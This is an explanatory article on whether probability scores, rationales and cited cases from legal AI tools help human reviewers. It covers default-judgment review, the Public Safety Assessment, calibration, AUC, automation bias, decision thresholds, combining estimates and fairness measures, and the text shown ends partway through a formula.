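# Probability scores and cited cases in legal AI tools: do they help human reviewers decide?

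## What the tools show a reviewer, and what it would mean for that to help

Legal decision-support tools are computer programs that give a judge, clerk or lawyer information about a case but leave the decision to them. In American criminal courts, some estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again after release. Newer ones use large language models, which process and generate text, to check the papers in a civil case against the law. Researchers have studied whether people decide better with these tools, and when the tools cause mistakes that people would not have made alone.

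A research attorney at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County might review a case in which a debt buyer, a company that purchases unpaid consumer debts, has sued a man who never answered. The company now asks for a default judgment, which the court can grant without a trial because he did not respond. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so she may be the only person who checks the claim. The file has about 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's attorneys spend four minutes on an average case and must verify over a dozen legal requirements, including that the company sued within four years of the man's last payment.

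A tool could show the reviewer a probability, such as a 10% chance that the filing is defective. It could also give a written reason for thinking that the company sued in time, and list past cases in which a court accepted or rejected similar filings. Few tools offer all of these. The Default Assistant, a Stanford research tool that Worledge and colleagues built for this kind of review, shows a recommendation ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short explanation and quotations from the file, but no probability or past cases.

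### Scores, reasons and citations

A risk score is a number or level for how likely a future event is, such as a defendant missing a court date. A confidence score is a number or label for how likely the tool's own answer is to be correct. Both can appear as a bare percentage, but they mean different things. A risk score of 50% may rest on excellent data showing that half of the people with the same record as the defendant miss a court date, and nobody can predict better from the record alone. A confidence score of 50% on a yes-or-no question means the tool's answer is no more likely to be correct than a coin toss.

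The reviewer can also check a confidence score, but not a risk score, before she decides. The Los Angeles attorney can open the file and see whether the filing is defective, whereas a judge at a bail hearing must decide before anyone knows whether the defendant will return to court. If she keeps him in jail, she will never learn whether he would have returned.

A tool's rationale is the reason it gives for its output, in whatever form. A rationale can be fluent and plausible without describing how the program reached its answer, and Worledge and colleagues cite research that found this in language models. They therefore attached quotations that users could check for themselves.

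Quotations of this kind are cited evidence, meaning passages from the file of the case under review. Cited precedent means past decisions in other cases, which the tool presents as similar to this one, whether or not they bind the court. Lawyers call both "citations", but the reader checks them differently. The attorney checks cited evidence by turning to the page. In one example from the Default Assistant, the quotation comes from page 2 of the complaint and dates the last payment to December 4, 2022. She can confirm in seconds that the date appears there. She then has to notice that this proves little, because a complaint contains only what the company alleges, and the law also requires a sworn declaration with evidence for the date. To check cited precedent, she has to establish that the earlier case exists, that the court decided it as the tool describes, and that its facts resemble those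 of her case in the respects that matter legally. The last of these is a legal judgment that she can't make by checking a single page.

### Calibration and discriminating power

Calibration and discriminating power are two separate measures of how good probability scores are. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, gives the example of released convicts with a predicted 10% chance of reoffending. If the model is well calibrated, close to 10% of them reoffend. Discriminating power is how well the scores separate cases that turn out differently.

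Suppose that a court receives 200 filings, of which 50 are defective. Tool A gives 100 of them a score of 10%, and 10 of those prove defective. It gives the other 100 a score of 40%, and 40 of those prove defective. Tool B gives all 200 filings a score of 25%. Tool C puts the filings in the same two groups as Tool A but gives them scores of 5% and 60%. (These are confidence scores in reverse: a 10% chance of a defect is 90% confidence in the answer "no defect". The arithmetic is the same for risk scores.)

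The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the cases into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |observed frequencyₖ − average scoreₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in group k and N is the total number of cases. For Tool C, the gaps are 0.05 (5% stated, 10% observed) and 0.20 (60% stated, 40% observed). Each group holds half the filings, so the error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125. Tools A and B both have an error of zero.

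To measure discriminating power, researchers mostly report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen defective filing has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Tool | Score for the 100 filings with 10 defects | Score for the 100 filings with 40 defects | ECE | AUC |
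|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 5% | 60% | 0.125 | 0.70 |

Which fault matters depends on how the attorney uses the number. If she has time to read only half of the filings closely, Tools A and C both direct her to the half with 40 of the 50 defects. Tool B is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting, so she has to pick blindly and can expect to find about 25. If she instead rejects, on the score alone, every filing rated more likely than not to be defective, she rejects none with Tool A and 100 with Tool C, 60 of which are sound.

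She or her court chooses the cut-off in that rule. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical, because a lower cut-off catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, and the data cannot show how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one defect. They also note that very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration.

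### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a US pretrial instrument that turns nine facts about a defendant into risk scores. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, developed it. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have introduced it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the courts that use the tool.

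The nine facts are:

- the person's age at arrest;
- whether the current offense is violent;
- whether another charge was pending;
- any prior misdemeanor conviction;
- any prior felony conviction;
- any prior violent conviction;
- any missed court date in the past two years;
- any older missed court date;
- any prior sentence to incarceration.

Different subsets of these are used to calculate three results: a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court, a score from 1 to 6 for new criminal arrest, and a flag, present or absent, for new violent criminal arrest. Higher scores mean higher risk. The second score estimates the risk of arrest, which includes a citation or summons, so it does not measure crime that the police never discover.

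The calculation is simple enough to do on paper, though the rules require courts to automate it. For example, a 22-year-old arrested for shoplifting might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one court date missed last year, but no felony or violent convictions and no past sentence to incarceration. Under the point weights in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), his total for failure to appear is 4 out of a possible 7, with one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. His total for new criminal activity is 7 out of 13, with two points for his age, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. A 23-year-old with the same record would have 5. Fixed tables then convert the totals to six-point scales. Under the *PSA Requirements* (2022) of Advancing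 Pretrial Policy & Research, courts may not merge the three results into one score, and each report must list the defendant's result on all nine factors. A judge can therefore see what went into the scores, but this gives only a limited rationale for them.

A score of 4 is a level and has no probability attached until somebody counts outcomes. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research explains in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* that a score of 1 went with a success rate of about 90% in the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, but that a court adopting the tool does not know its own rates until it has used the PSA and analyzed the results. Some courts print percentages anyway. In the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, the likelihood of appearing in court falls from 89% at a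 score of 1 to 65% at a score of 6, and the likelihood of staying free of arrest falls from 91% to 47%. It makes sense to ask whether scores are calibrated only once they have probabilities attached.

According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the PSA itself "does not recommend release, conditions of release, or detention". The recommendation comes from a second instrument, a grid with one score along each side and a release level, chosen by local officials, in each box. The organization calls this grid a release conditions matrix, and some courts call it a decision-making framework. *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), a study of how judges respond to the PSA, explains that the scores come from the same algorithm everywhere, while the recommendations usually reflect local policy goals, statutes and resources such as staff for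 supervision.

The same risk scores can lead to very different recommendations. Suppose a defendant scores 3 for failure to appear and 6 for new arrest. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a 6 on either scale leads to "No Release Recommended" if state law allows detention for the charge. The Calaveras matrix assigns the same pair of scores to Level 3 release, with phone check-ins and an office visit once a month. The difference is partly due to the documents' purposes. In the model that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research promotes, the judge uses the matrix only after deciding to release the person, so detention is not one of its options. New Jersey's framework also covers whether to detain.

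New Jersey also lets the charge override the scores. A murder charge leads to a recommendation against release whatever the scores are, and certain other charges raise the recommendation by one level. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, in *Responsible Use of the PSA*, advises against both practices and warns that automatic increases can undermine the research basis of the tool. The organization's own guide also gives an argument for overrides. A person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge scores very low, and under the grid alone he might be released with few or no conditions. Many courts decide against allowing that, which may be sensible, but it is a policy choice that does not follow from the roughly 750,000 case records behind the PSA.

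A judge who departs from the recommendation may therefore accept the man's score of 6 but disagree with her county about what that score should lead to. Researchers call any human decision that departs from a tool's recommendation an override, so a count of overrides combines disagreements about the score with disagreements about what it should lead to.

The outcome of a single case can't show whether a risk score was accurate, because people with a good chance of appearing in court still sometimes fail to. Only the results of many cases with the same score can test it. In May 2018, for example, a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin, set bail for Eddie Armstrong, who faced several misdemeanor charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner thought it a "close call" and followed the PSA-based recommendation to release him on a signature bond, a written promise with no money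 down. PBS Wisconsin reported that Armstrong came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but broke his promise a little more than two months after that. Neither outcome shows whether his score was accurate. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) compared many cases in Dane County and found similar rates of missed court dates across the failure-to-appear scores, which suggests that the scores did little there to distinguish people who would miss court from people who would appear.

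### Reliance, and the tests of help

Even an accurate tool helps only if people use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice while discounting information that contradicts it. Aviation psychologists have long studied it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the European Union's AI Act names it and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of it. They believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

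In a summary of the research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. Omissions are the greater worry for the Los Angeles attorney, because the defendant is not there to object if the tool marks a time-barred claim as "Satisfied" and she moves on.

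Automation bias is a tendency in a person, but researchers can record only whether that person accepted the advice and whether the advice was right.

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts** | appropriate reliance | over-reliance |
| **The reviewer rejects** | under-reliance | appropriate reliance |

An override rate alone does not show how often the reviewer was right to override the tool or to accept its answer. If a tool is right on 90 of 100 requirements and a reviewer overrides it ten times, she may finish with anywhere from 80 to 100 correct answers, depending on which ones she overrides. An accepted error also doesn't always count against the tool, because she might have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes a measure that accounts for this by tracking how often wrong advice overturns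 a judgment that the person had first got right.

A stronger standard is complementary performance, in which the human with the tool does better than either the human or the tool alone. Suppose the attorney, unaided, gets 85 of the 100 requirements right, including 8 of the 10 on which the tool is wrong. With the tool, she gets 89 of the 90 where its advice is correct and 3 of the 10 where it is wrong, for a total of 92. This is complementary performance, because she gets 85 right alone and the tool gets 90. But she also makes five more mistakes than before on the requirements the tool gets wrong. Whether the overall gain is worth those mistakes depends on what they are, since five missed errors in a debtor's address do less harm than five judgments on debts too old to sue for.

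There are therefore three separate tests of whether an aid helps: accuracy, what happens when the tool is wrong, and time. An attorney with four minutes for a case benefits from a tool that halves her work without changing her accuracy, provided she did not save the time by ceasing to check. A good tool does not guarantee any of these benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that a risk tool can outperform judges on its own and still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

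Reviews of the evidence differ on how common over-reliance is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence for automation bias in tasks with generative AI has accumulated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance in the studies of criminal risk tools, where judges often override the advice. The findings are compatible, since relying on a six-point score is different from relying on a paragraph of confident prose.

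All of these tests need a right answer to compare with the decision, and legal questions do not always have one. For default judgments, trained readers can take their time with the file and determine whether the documents meet each requirement. Where the question is open to legal argument, there may be no agreed answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone could then prove automation bias had occurred. Bail decisions have a further problem, which researchers call selective labels, because the outcome is visible only for some decisions. A court can count how many of the people it released missed a hearing or were arrested again, but it cannot directly observe how many of the people it kept in jail could safely have been released.

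## Theory: when a score or a cited case can improve a decision

Besides considering the probability, an attorney deciding on a filing has to weigh the harm of rejecting a valid filing against the harm of granting a defective one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, turns that comparison into a cut-off for the probability.

### From a probability to a decision

Call the probability of a defect p. If the attorney rejects the filing, she makes a mistake when it is sound, which has a probability of 1 − p. Call the cost of that mistake c_FP, for a false positive. If she grants the filing, she makes a mistake when it is defective, at a cost of c_FN, for a false negative. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Her expected cost is then (1 − p) × c_FP if she rejects and p × c_FN if she grants. Rejecting is cheaper when p × c_FN is larger than (1 − p) × c_FP,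 which rearranges to:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose that granting a defective filing is four times as bad as rejecting a valid one, because the company can correct its papers and file again, while the man may lose part of his wages. The cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, so the attorney should reject a filing with a 25% chance of a defect, even though it is probably sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies the same reasoning to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the cut-off for conviction is 0.9. In a civil case where the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5.

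The cut-off also determines how useful a score is. In the earlier example, Tools A, B and C scored 200 filings, 50 of them defective. An attorney with no tool knows only that 25% of all filings are defective. The table gives the total cost of her mistakes if she applies the cut-off to that 25% or, when she has a tool, to its scores.

| Tool | Cut-off 0.2 (mistakes cost 1 and 4) | Cut-off 0.5 (both mistakes cost 1) |
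|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 50 |
| A (scores of 10% and 40%) | 100 | 50 |
| B (25% for every filing) | 150 | 50 |
| C (scores of 5% and 60%) | 100 | 70 |

A score can improve a decision only when it moves some cases across the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.2, she would reject every filing without a tool, and Tool A saves her money by letting her grant the 100 filings with a score of 10%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the cut-off is 0.5 and Tool A is worth nothing to her, because its scores of 10% and 40% are both below the cut-off and she grants every filing with or without it. Tool C's miscalibration does no harm at 0.2, because its scores fall on the same side of the cut-off as the true frequencies, but at 0.5 it leads her to reject 60 sound filings.

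The ratio between the two kinds of mistake depends on how the probabilities are spread across cases, not only on the cut-off. With Tool A and a cut-off of 0.2, the attorney wrongly rejects 60 filings and wrongly grants 10, a ratio of six to one, although she weighted one mistake four times as heavily as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a 0.9 threshold for conviction.

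Not everyone accepts that correct decisions have zero cost. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) defends this assumption for criminal judges because a correct conviction and a correct acquittal both give the defendant what he deserves. The critics it names, including the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, allow that the two may differ in value. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a more practical error, measuring costs from different starting points. In the costs supplied with a well-known dataset on bank loans, refusing a good customer has a cost of 1 and refusing a bad one has a cost of 0, though the bank lends nothing and has the same cash either way.

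This matters if the attorney uses a score to choose which filings to read closely, since reading takes time whether or not she finds a defect. Suppose a close reading carries a loss of 0.5 and catches every defect, and a missed defect still carries a loss of 4. She should then read whenever 4p exceeds 0.5, so the cut-off for p is 0.125.

An attorney who uses a score only to direct her attention also avoids a legal objection. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical case in which a bus runs down a color-blind woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. The company is probably liable, but most people feel that the woman should not win on that figure alone. Philosophers call such a figure naked statistical evidence. Some defenders of probability in court reply that the feeling is a bias, because eyewitnesses are often wrong too. An attorney who rejected a filing merely because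 40% of filings with its score are defective would face the same objection. If she instead uses the score as a reason to open the file, she can base her decision on what she finds there.

### Adding the reviewer's own findings

Suppose that a filing has a score of 0.10, and that the attorney notices a mismatch between the account number in the complaint and the one on the bank statement. Among filings with this score, such a mismatch is nine times as likely in a defective filing as in a sound one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, has a convenient form for this:

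posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A score of 0.10 means the prior odds of a defect are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives posterior odds of 9 to 9, a probability of 0.5. Counting filings gives the same answer. Of 1,000 filings with a score of 0.10, 100 are defective and 900 are sound. If the mismatch appears in 90 of the defective filings and 90 of the sound ones, half of the filings with a mismatch are defective.

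If the tool had already compared the account numbers and weighted the mismatch correctly, however, the right answer is still 0.10. The rest of the filing must have looked very clean, because without the mismatch the odds would have been 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. The mismatch raised the odds to 1 to 9. An attorney who multiplies by nine again counts the mismatch twice and arrives at 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.2, she rejects a filing that she should grant.

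The reviewer's facts can also partly overlap with the tool's. Perhaps the tool did not use the account numbers but did use the fact that the debt had been sold several times, and records tend to get lost in such sales. The score then already reflects part of what the mismatch indicates. Among filings with that score, a mismatch might be only three times as likely in defective filings as in sound ones, which gives odds of 3 to 9 and a probability of 0.25.

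Courts have made similar mistakes without any software. In a Los Angeles robbery trial in the 1960s, a mathematician testifying for the prosecution multiplied the frequencies of the robbers' features, including a beard and a mustache, as if they were unrelated. He reached 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted a couple who matched the description. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction because men with beards often have mustaches. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a pediatrician squared a 1 in 8,543 chance of sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that genes or surroundings may predispose a family to such deaths, which would make a second death more likely after a first.

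A judge who uses the Public Safety Assessment can avoid double counting by comparing her own findings with the nine factors listed in its report. Two of the 22-year-old shoplifter's four failure-to-appear points came from one missed court date, so a judge who raises her estimate because of that date counts it twice. Employment is not among the nine factors, so she can adjust her estimate for a letter from his new employer if she has some idea how much a job matters. When a language model gives only a confidence score of 90%, the attorney cannot tell which of her findings the score already reflects.

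### How two calibrated estimates can combine badly

To apply Bayes' theorem, the attorney needs to know how common a fact is among filings with a given score, and she rarely does. She is more likely to form her own impression and then use a rule of thumb, such as averaging it with the score or going with whichever is further from 50%. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that such rules can do badly even when every party's probabilities are calibrated. Any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will, in some situations, make more mistakes than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

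In a small example, a tool and a reviewer each estimate the chance of a defect in 350 filings, and each estimate is either 10% or 60%. Every mistake counts equally, so the cut-off is 50%.

| Tool's estimate | Reviewer's estimate | Filings | Defective filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 270 | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 60% | 20 | 0 |

A tool and a reviewer can both be perfectly calibrated and still make worse decisions when their estimates are averaged. In a hypothetical set of 350 filings, the tool gives 300 filings a 10% chance of being defective, and 30 of them are. It gives the other 50 a 60% chance, and 30 of those are. The reviewer's estimates have the same totals, but she and the tool disagree about some filings. If each treats a filing as defective when the estimate is above 50%, each gets 300 right alone. If the reviewer averages the two estimates,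 she gets only 270 right, because the average is 35% whenever they disagree, and every filing on which they disagree is defective. Going with the more confident estimate produces the same mistakes, since 10% is further from 50% than 60% is.

She could get all 350 right by rejecting the filings on which they disagree and granting the rest, but she can't learn this from calibration. Peng and colleagues find that, in the methods of combining predictions that do work, either the predictions are independent or someone has learned from past data how the predictions and the outcomes vary together. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) reaches a related result in its model, where a person who gives the tool the same weight in every case can never achieve complementary performance. She has to give the tool more weight in the kinds of case where it does better than she does, and there must be some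 kinds where she does better.

The one exception to Peng and colleagues' theorem is that following a calibrated party is always safe when that party is completely certain. Following a party that is 95% sure is not always safe, because it may be right far less often than that in the cases where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest letting either the human or the algorithm decide, and using the other only to correct obvious mistakes.

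### The alignment theorem

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) examine what properties a confidence score needs for a rational person to use it well. They assume that such a person never becomes less inclined to act when the tool's probability or her own rises and everything else stays the same. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when she and the tool both estimate a 70% chance of benefit would also treat him if both estimates were 80%. They call a decision rule with this property monotone.

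In the table of 350 filings, the best policy is not monotone. Among the filings the reviewer puts at 60%, all those with a tool estimate of 10% are defective, and none with a tool estimate of 60% are. To get every filing right, she would have to reject the filings in this group with the lower tool estimate and accept those with the higher one. The best monotone policy is to reject a filing whenever either estimate is 60%, which gets 330 right.

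Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many such situations, in which the tool is perfectly calibrated and positive cases are more frequent when the person is more confident, yet every monotone policy performs worse than the best policy. Improving the model may not help, because even a score that equals the true probability given the tool's inputs averages over any information that only the person has.

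The condition they add is alignment between the tool's confidence and the person's. Write b for the tool's probability and h for the person's. A tool is perfectly aligned if, whenever b₁ ≤ b₂ and h₁ ≤ h₂,

P(defect | b₁, h₁) ≤ P(defect | b₂, h₂)

In words, the frequency of defects never falls when either estimate, or both, rises. When this holds, some monotone policy is optimal. The full definition allows small violations, in that the inequality may fail by up to α and the analyst may leave out a fraction α/2 of the possible cases at each level of the person's confidence. If correct decisions incur no loss, the best monotone policy then loses at most α × (c_FN + 1.5 × c_FP) more per case than the best policy of any kind. With c_FP = 1 and c_FN = 4, this bound is 5.5α. An α of 0.1 therefore allows an extra loss of up to 0.55 per filing, more than twice the 0.25 per filing that Tool A saved,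 so the guarantee is weak unless the alignment is very close. It also establishes only that a good monotone policy exists, and the reviewer still has to find it.

Developers can produce alignment by calibrating the tool separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, for filings the reviewer gave 60%, they would change the tool's 10% scores to 100% and its 60% scores to zero. For filings she gave 10%, they would change the tool's 10% scores to zero and its 60% scores to 100%. The new scores would separate the defective filings from the rest perfectly. But the reviewer has to record her own estimate before she sees the score, and the developers need enough past cases with known outcomes at every level of her confidence. An attorney with four minutes for a case may not have time to record estimates, and a bail court has no outcomes for the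 people it detained.

The two researchers also examined 15,063 existing judgments by 471 participants in the United States on four nonlegal tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognizing cities in photographs and guessing people's incomes. Participants raised their own estimates more when the tool's probability was higher, as the assumption of monotone policies implies. People with the tool outperformed the tool alone only in recognizing cities, the task where alignment was closest. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution about this result. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, later found that closer alignment went with better decisions in a card game.

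### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

An attorney who can check whether the tool is right doesn't need to weigh its estimate against her own. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check the tool's answer. In the paper's example, a person has to determine whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the tool only answers "yes", she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can trace it and quickly see whether it works. She then has to solve only the mazes where the drawn route fails, so she and the tool together can do better than either alone, even if the tool is less accurate than she is.

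By this standard, an explanation does not have to describe how the program reached its answer. A valid route settles the question no matter how the program found it. An accurate account of the program's reasoning, meanwhile, may not help anyone check the answer. Fok and Weld imagine a tool that labels a movie review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced the label. The phrases are enthusiastic, but the review ends by calling the movie terrible. The highlights make the wrong label look plausible, and a person has to read the whole review to find the error.

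Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed it, and in those three people did as well with just the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public.

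Cited evidence fits the argument well when the question is whether the file contains something. The Los Angeles attorneys have less than 20 seconds for each requirement, which is enough to read a quotation on a numbered page but not to search 55 pages. If the tool marks a requirement as "Satisfied" and quotes the sworn declaration that satisfies it, they can confirm this in the time they have. They can't confirm "Not Satisfied" this way when the reason is a missing document, because no quotation can show that something is absent from the file. Fok and Weld point out that mazes have the same asymmetry, since finding an invalid route does not prove that there is no valid one.

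A quotation also cannot rule out a contradiction elsewhere in the file. The complaint might date the last payment to December 2022, while an account statement 30 pages later gives a date in 2019. Fok and Weld consider a similar problem, in which a person must say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They expect that drawing the route to one exit would not help much, but drawing the shortest route to each of the three would. The equivalent for the attorney would be a tool that quotes every passage in the file about the last payment. Reviewers may still skip a check that is easy to do, so trials of quoted evidence are needed.

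Cited precedent is harder to verify because its relevance is a legal judgment. Fok and Weld, drawing on research on groups, distinguish intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental tasks, which do not. Suppose the earlier court refused a filing because the company's witness knew nothing about the original bank's records. In the present case, the witness used to work at the bank, but in another department. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that difference matters, and reading the earlier decision more carefully might not settle it. The citation also doesn't show whether other courts have ruled the opposite way.

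Some precedents are much easier to apply. If a higher court has held that a particular form of declaration is never sufficient, and the company used that form, the attorney can match the holding to the facts almost as easily as she checks a quotation. Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a spectrum, and precedents can fall at many points along it.

A judge at a bail hearing can't use any explanation to verify a risk score, but she can check the inputs. If the report lists a missed court date that belongs to another man with the same name, she can catch the error. Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of appropriate reliance when chance affects the outcome. Under that definition, a judge who follows sound advice to release a man with a 90% chance of returning to court has over-relied on the tool if he doesn't return. They would instead assess her reliance by whether the tool could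 be expected to do better than she would in a case like his.

### What a small set of similar cases can show

Suppose that a tool shows the attorney ten similar filings, and that courts refused seven of them. Even in ideal conditions, ten cases are too few to establish a 70% chance that her court should refuse the present one. The exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying refusal rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If the true rate were 35%, only about 2.5% of samples of ten would contain seven or more refusals, and if it were 93%, about as few would contain seven or fewer. If courts refused exactly half of such filings, seven or more refusals would still occur in about 17% of samples. Three refusals in three cases are compatible with a rate as low as 29%. With 70 refusals in 100 cases, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%.

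These intervals hold only if the cases are a fair sample of similar filings, and a legal database may not provide one. If courts refuse 100 of every 1,000 such filings, and judges write a decision for every refusal but for only one in 20 grants, the database will contain 100 refusals and 45 grants. A tool that draws ten cases from it at random will show about seven refusals on average, although the true refusal rate is 10%. Drawing more cases from the same database would narrow the interval but not bring it closer to 10%.

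Someone must also decide which cases count as similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the reference class problem and gives the example of a person who both smokes and exercises. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of people who exercise regularly have lung cancer, neither figure gives that person's own risk. A filing likewise belongs to one group by company, another by age and another by type of declaration, and courts may refuse each group at a different rate. A search program that ranks cases by similarity chooses among these groups, usually without showing the attorney how. The cases also record what courts did, which may differ from what they should have done. If busy reviewers missed defects in the past, the refusal rate understates how many filings were defective.

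The attorney may see the ten cases alongside a prediction from the same model and take them as a second opinion. But some programs make a prediction by finding the most similar past cases and counting their outcomes. If such a program finds seven refusals in ten cases and predicts a 70% chance of refusal, the prediction is just the share of those cases that were refused. Someone who starts from even odds, moves to 7 to 3 because of the score and then multiplies the odds by 7/3 again because of the cases will reach 84% by counting the same ten decisions twice.

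A language model that makes its prediction first and then searches for cases can also carry a mistake from one step into the next. If it misreads a credit card debt as a medical one, it may predict the wrong result and then retrieve medical debt cases that support that result. When three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, but their agreement adds nothing if all three rely on the same misreading. A search that ran without access to the prediction and returned cases on both sides would come closer to independent support, though it could still be based on the model's misreading of the file.

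This arithmetic doesn't apply when the attorney uses a case for its legal reasoning. One binding decision can settle a question regardless of what courts did in the other nine cases, and even a non-binding one may raise an argument she had not considered. Its value then depends on whether the reasoning is sound and covers the facts of her case.

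## Audits of the tools: whether the scores are calibrated and the citations sound

A score or a citation can help a reviewer only if it is sound, and theorists have mostly assumed that the reviewer knows how sound it is. Researchers audit risk instruments by comparing scores with what defendants later did. They audit language models by asking questions with known answers and looking up the sources the models cite.

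### How well risk instruments predict

Researchers validate a risk instrument by obtaining the scores of people whom courts have released and counting how many later missed a hearing or were arrested again. The share of correct predictions is a poor summary of the results. If only 4% are arrested again, a tool that predicts that no one will be is right 96% of the time but gives a judge no information.

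Most studies therefore report the AUC. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize a review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker discloses little about how it works. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, close to the 0.70 of Tool A in the earlier example. Another review, of nine instruments used in sentencing, found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples may explain some of the extremes.

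More complex models may not do much better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence for machine learning in this field as mixed. They suggest that complex models gain most from rich data such as text or video, whereas risk instruments use only a few facts, such as age and criminal history.

Two tools can have the same AUC even when only one of them is calibrated, as Tools A and C showed. So a judge in Calaveras County who reads that a defendant has a 65% chance of appearing in court can't tell from the tool's AUC whether to believe that figure, and few validation studies report more than the AUC.

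Selective labels also affect these studies. Suppose judges detain defendants who have threatened a witness, a fact the instrument does not record. The people they release may then be safer than the people they detain with the same score, so a study of released people would understate the average risk of everyone with that score.

### Calibration and error rates across racial groups

A review of 11 studies found that pretrial instruments predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though three reported lower accuracy for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that this finding rests on one measure of fairness, predictive parity. A tool has predictive parity if the people it labels high-risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. Fewer studies report equalized odds, which requires the same rates of false positives and false negatives in every group.

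A tool can satisfy the first measure and badly fail the second. Suppose a tool gives every defendant a score of either 20% or 60%, and both scores are perfectly calibrated in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 20% | 250 | 750 |
| New arrests among them | 50 | 150 |
| People with a score of 60% | 750 | 250 |
| New arrests among them | 450 | 150 |
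| Overall rate of new arrests | 50% | 30% |
| High scores among people with no new arrest | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Low scores among people with a new arrest | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A score of 60% means the same thing in both groups, yet a person who stays out of trouble is about four times as likely to have a high score in Group 1. The reason is arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest. Let PPV be the share of high-scoring people who have a new arrest, and TPR the share of people with a new arrest who had a high score. The false positive rate is then:

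FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

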